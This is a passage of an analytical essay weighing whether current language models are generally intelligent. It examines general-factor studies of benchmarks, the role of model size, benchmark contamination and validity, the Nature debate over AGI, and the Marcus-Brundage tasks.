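| People, for comparison | | | 0.45 to 0.50 | 40% to 50% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% of what all the factors explain |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Not given | 75% |
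| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 (over eight tests) | 90% |

In most of these studies the general factor is stronger than in people. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* likewise finds that one dimension summarizes 39 benchmarks well. Burnell and colleagues, the exception, found three factors, which they call comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that don't cover enough kinds of ability. Nine of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used come from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and none tests spatial ability.

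The factor is also stronger in models because they give steadier results than people, who get tired or distracted. Dividing a correlation by the reliability of the tests roughly corrects for this. With the reliabilities that Ilić and Gignac cite, the human correlation rises to about 0.6 and the models' to 0.75, so noise accounts for nearly half the gap.

A strong general factor means that models which beat others on one test tend to beat them on the rest. This can be true even if every model is poor, so it doesn't show that any of them is generally intelligent. One of the 12 tests, Winogrande, has questions such as which is small, the garage or the backyard, if John moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space. Half the models got at least 79% right, where guessing would give 50%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, half got less than 9%. The correlation between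 the two tests was still 0.69, even though a typical model got most of the first right and failed almost all of the second.

### Whether size explains the correlations

In a school for children aged 6 to 16, shoe size and reading ability are correlated because older children have bigger feet and have been reading for longer. Differences in size and release date may similarly cause different abilities to be correlated across language models. Developers make each new generation bigger and train it on more data, and it gets better at nearly everything.

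The figures that Burnell and colleagues published allow a rough check. If $x$ and $y$ are two abilities and $z$ is the logarithm of model size, the correlation between the abilities with size held constant is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Comprehension has a correlation of 0.70 with size, reasoning 0.51 and text prediction 0.49. The formula then gives these results:

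| Pair of abilities | Published correlation | With size held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Comprehension and text prediction | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Text prediction and reasoning | 0.22 | −0.04 |

Among these models, skill at predicting text gave no information about reasoning ability beyond what model size already gave. Training models to follow instructions was also associated with better reasoning but worse text prediction. These estimates are very uncertain because they come from only 29 models, all from 2023 or earlier, but they fit the history of language models, which wrote well long before they reasoned well.

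In Kearns's much larger sample, controlling for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains less than half of the variation in the dominant factor, so the results support a weaker claim than Kearns's conclusion that the factor is a stand-in for size. The factor splits into several smaller ones in Kearns's preferred analysis, which controls for size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. But the S-shaped curve produces nearly the same split without controlling for size.

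Krakauer removed the effect of release date instead. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive, so the general rise over time is only part of the explanation. Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, because the correlations that remain after removing it are mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weak evidence, because removing the general factor forces a model's remaining scores to nearly cancel out, so a model that is above average on one test has to be below average on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

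Even if size explained everything, the general factor could be real, with size as its cause, much as some psychologists think efficient brains cause *g*. But a correlation that comes from developers improving everything at once may weaken when they start to train for particular skills. Krakauer finds some sign of this in 2024, when the general factor's share fell from 92% in one group of models to 77% in the next, though each group had only seven models.

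The evidence is thinner for agency and memory. Epoch AI finds that METR's time horizons, a measure of agency, correlate highly with other benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will differ on almost any task. The studies by Burnell, Ilić, Kearns, Krakauer and their co-authors include no test of memory beyond a single conversation. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, which suggests that a machine can entirely lack this ability while being strong in others. The second premise therefore seems roughly right for reading, knowledge, reasoning and programming, plausible for agency and wrong for lasting memory.

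### What the tests measure

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. One check is whether its scores correlate with those of other tests of the same ability, and less strongly with those of tests of different abilities.

HellaSwag scores correlate more strongly with scores on a reading test than with scores on the reasoning tests it was grouped with. In a typical question, the model reads about a woman with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and must say what happens next. Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag as a test of reasoning about new problems, along with two tests of mathematical reasoning. It correlated at 0.45 and 0.58 with those two, but at 0.95 with Winogrande, which they classed as a reading test. Burnell and colleagues also found that HellaSwag belonged with the comprehension tests. A high score on it is therefore doubtful evidence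 of reasoning, even if every question is fair and no model has seen the answers.

Training data often includes the answers to benchmark problems. This is called contamination, and it happens easily because many benchmarks are public and developers train on much of the internet. Suppose a model can solve half of a benchmark's problems and has memorized the answers to a random 30%. It will score 65%, since it gets the memorized 30% right and half of the other 70%.

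Developers can also train towards a test without using its actual questions, for example by generating thousands of similar ones. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, cites medical studies in which models stayed accurate when researchers withheld key information, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions. A model that can answer without the information a doctor would need is probably using some other clue, so its score is weak evidence of medical skill. Kearns cites similar findings in arithmetic, where changing the names in a problem can shift the results considerably.

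Faulty questions cause errors in the other direction, making scores too low. SWE-bench Verified has models repair bugs in real software and grades the repairs by running tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark (September 2026), at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a perfect programmer would score only about 84% if those tests rejected every correct repair. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, so a model that remembered them could score too high.

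Kearns hopes that combining many imperfect benchmarks will give a better estimate of the ability behind them. This works when the errors are unrelated, such as a mislabelled answer in one benchmark and an ambiguous question in another. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses results from more than 4,000 models to separate such noise from real differences in ability. But if a company trains towards all the well-known benchmarks at once, its scores rise together and the average is as misleading as the individual scores. Such training would also strengthen the general factor, so a failure of the third premise can make the second look better supported than it is.

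Private tests reduce these problems, which is one reason the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games are better evidence than most older benchmarks. The third premise has to be judged separately for each test.

### The argument in *Nature*

The *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues is the most developed case for the fourth premise. It starts from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. No single test settles the matter, according to the authors, but evidence accumulates. Johnson describes their three tiers:

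| Tier | Examples of evidence | Do current models meet it, according to the comment? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy, adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since few people meet it |

They argue that people judge one another's intelligence by behaviour alone, usually on much weaker evidence than models now provide, and that demanding more of a machine would be a bias in favour of humans.

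The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, calls this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation and says it must use all the available information. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if the shopper learned that many people were making convincing imitations. Similarly, knowing that a human wrote an answer without a phone is relevant to what we can infer from the answer.

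Bayes' rule makes the disagreement more precise. What matters is how much more likely the behaviour is if the system is generally intelligent than if it isn't:

$$\frac{P(\text{general} \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(\text{not general} \mid \text{behaviour})} = \frac{P(\text{general})}{P(\text{not general})} \times \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{general})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{not general})}$$

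Passing an exam can be weaker evidence of general intelligence for a machine than for a person, so treating the two passes differently isn't a bias. Suppose a generally intelligent candidate passes a hard exam 90% of the time. If a person without general intelligence would pass only 1% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the person has it by 90. If a machine without it would pass 45% of the time, because it has trained on thousands of similar exams, a pass only doubles the odds.

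In reply, Chen and colleagues make the good point that models have passed a great many tests. Seven passes that each double the odds of general intelligence multiply them by 128, more than the single human pass does, but only if the passes are independent. If training on similar material explains all seven, the seventh adds very little to the first. Tests that are unlike anything in the training data, and unlike one another, provide much stronger evidence than another exam.

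Maudlin goes further and denies that outputs alone could ever establish intelligence, because a lookup table like Block's could produce the same outputs without being intelligent. This shows that intelligent behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but not that the behaviour is weak evidence, since nobody could build such a table.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and models aren't comparable black boxes. Engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens, which Vannacci thinks is enough to explain what the models do. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that token prediction couldn't fully explain. But GPT-2 and current models both predict tokens, and only current models can solve olympiad problems, so token prediction alone doesn't explain the most important difference between them.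 The standard would also be impossible to meet, and people would still be intelligent even if neuroscientists explained the brain completely.

The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus is stronger where it points to a specific weakness. They describe a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers. This bears on how Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models invent facts. They reply that people also have false memories and state them confidently. A commenter at Daily Nous objects that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her own knowledge is shaky, and that models are much less predictable.

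The three authors take the study to show that similar outputs can hide different processes. They add the example of pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen, without any general capacity for reasoning. Both examples are fair warnings against relying on a few tests. But the news study found the difference by also looking at how the models responded to uncertainty, and testing the pigeons on other tasks would soon show their limits. The examples therefore support broader testing more than they support giving up on behaviour as evidence.

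Their economic evidence is weaker because it doesn't directly test what a model can do. They cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and surveys in which few firms report large returns. The estimate is a forecast, and the survey results partly reflect how slowly companies change their work.

Part of the dispute is about the meaning of AGI. Marcus and his co-authors accuse others of weakening the term, which they say originally required flexible and reliable competence in new situations. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that the comment in *Nature* defines general intelligence by what humans can do, yet calls it human-centred to count abilities that involve the body.

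The comment also plays down learning. It says that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is just as good a player as one who took one year. That is true of chess skill, but Chollet argues that skill and intelligence differ, and most people would call the faster learner more talented. If general intelligence includes learning new work after deployment, olympiad medals do little to establish it.

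*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the comment, suggests that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so AI has it in one sense but not in another. This view probably fits the evidence better than either side's conclusion. The expert tier is good evidence of broad reasoning ability, but it is not enough to establish general intelligence if that includes lasting memory or learning on the job.

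### Earlier signs that machines met

People have been wrong before about which abilities are sufficient signs of general intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, but it could do nothing except play chess. Go has far too many possible moves for that method, and many players thought it required human intuition. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in 2016, but it couldn't play chess.

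In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque made a more careful attempt, proposing Winograd schemas as an alternative to the Turing test. These are questions like the one about the garage and the backyard, written in pairs so that changing a word or two reverses the answer. Grammar alone doesn't determine the answer, so a machine would supposedly need common sense. By 2019 language models with extra training on similar problems were getting more than 90% right, although they were still poor at most kinds of reasoning.

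In each case, people expected machines to do the task the way humans do, but the machines did it in other ways. The expectation was natural, because a person needs years of thought to play chess well and uses common sense to work out which place is small.

This history is a reason for caution about any single sign, including a long time horizon or a high score on unfamiliar games. It is a weaker objection to the current evidence as a whole, because Deep Blue and AlphaGo each did one thing, while a current model can write a program, discuss a contract and solve a new mathematics problem. Researchers can observe this range directly instead of inferring it from one ability.

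### Whether sceptics keep moving the standard

It is sometimes reasonable to change a test of general intelligence after a machine passes it, though supporters of AGI claims often complain when sceptics switch to a harder one. After Deep Blue's victory, anyone could see how it had won and that it couldn't play even a simple card game. Critics who then dropped chess as a standard were learning from evidence that it had been a mistake.

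The complaint is fairer when a critic drops a standard only because a machine has met it, without pointing to anything important that the machine still can't do. It is also fair when the new standard would exclude nearly all people. If AGI means human-level ability, a machine shouldn't have to make revolutionary discoveries to qualify, which is why Chen and colleagues don't require their highest tier. Toby Walsh's test is that nobody can find a trivial thing an eight-year-old can do and the system can't. Because the test has no fixed list of tasks, nobody could ever be sure that a system had passed.

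Supporters, like sceptics, can change the standard for AGI. A company lowers it, for example, if it defines AGI as the ability to do most paid work but later announces AGI based on a benchmark result.

### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

One remedy is to agree on the test in advance. At the end of 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The bet has ten tasks:

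- Follow a new film, understand its plot and characters, and summarize it accurately.
- Do the same for a new novel.
- Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.
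- Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.
- Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar.
- Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage treat success on at least eight of their tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The variety of the tasks is a strength, since no single trick would work for a film, a legal brief and a video game.

GPT-6 Astra has relevant results on only a few of the tasks. Its ARC-AGI-3 scores are relevant to learning new games, though those games are much smaller than most commercial ones. It also worked on formalizing the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, but the task about proofs requires being able to formalize any proof in the literature. A different OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, so it can't count as Astra's discovery. Even a generous judge who accepted all three would have five more tasks to go, and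 the benchmark results that the AGI Society lists for Astra don't directly test the rest.

Failing this test, however, would be weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. Three of the ten tasks require prize-winning work, and a system can miss at most two tasks, so it must succeed in at least one of those three. Hardly any person could do that and pass the other seven as well. Passing is therefore better treated as a sufficient sign of general intelligence than as a necessary one. Forrester makes much the same point in complaining that parts of the test look like superintelligence. The test also has no task that requires a system to remember or improve over weeks of work.

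Agreeing on a test in advance stops either side from changing the standard later, but it doesn't make the test valid. Beating the world chess champion was a clear standard decades before a machine met it, yet meeting it didn't demonstrate general intelligence. Developers can also train for the tasks on a published list. A better version of the bet would fix the range of tasks and the pass mark in advance, and have independent judges choose the specific tasks only after training is finished.
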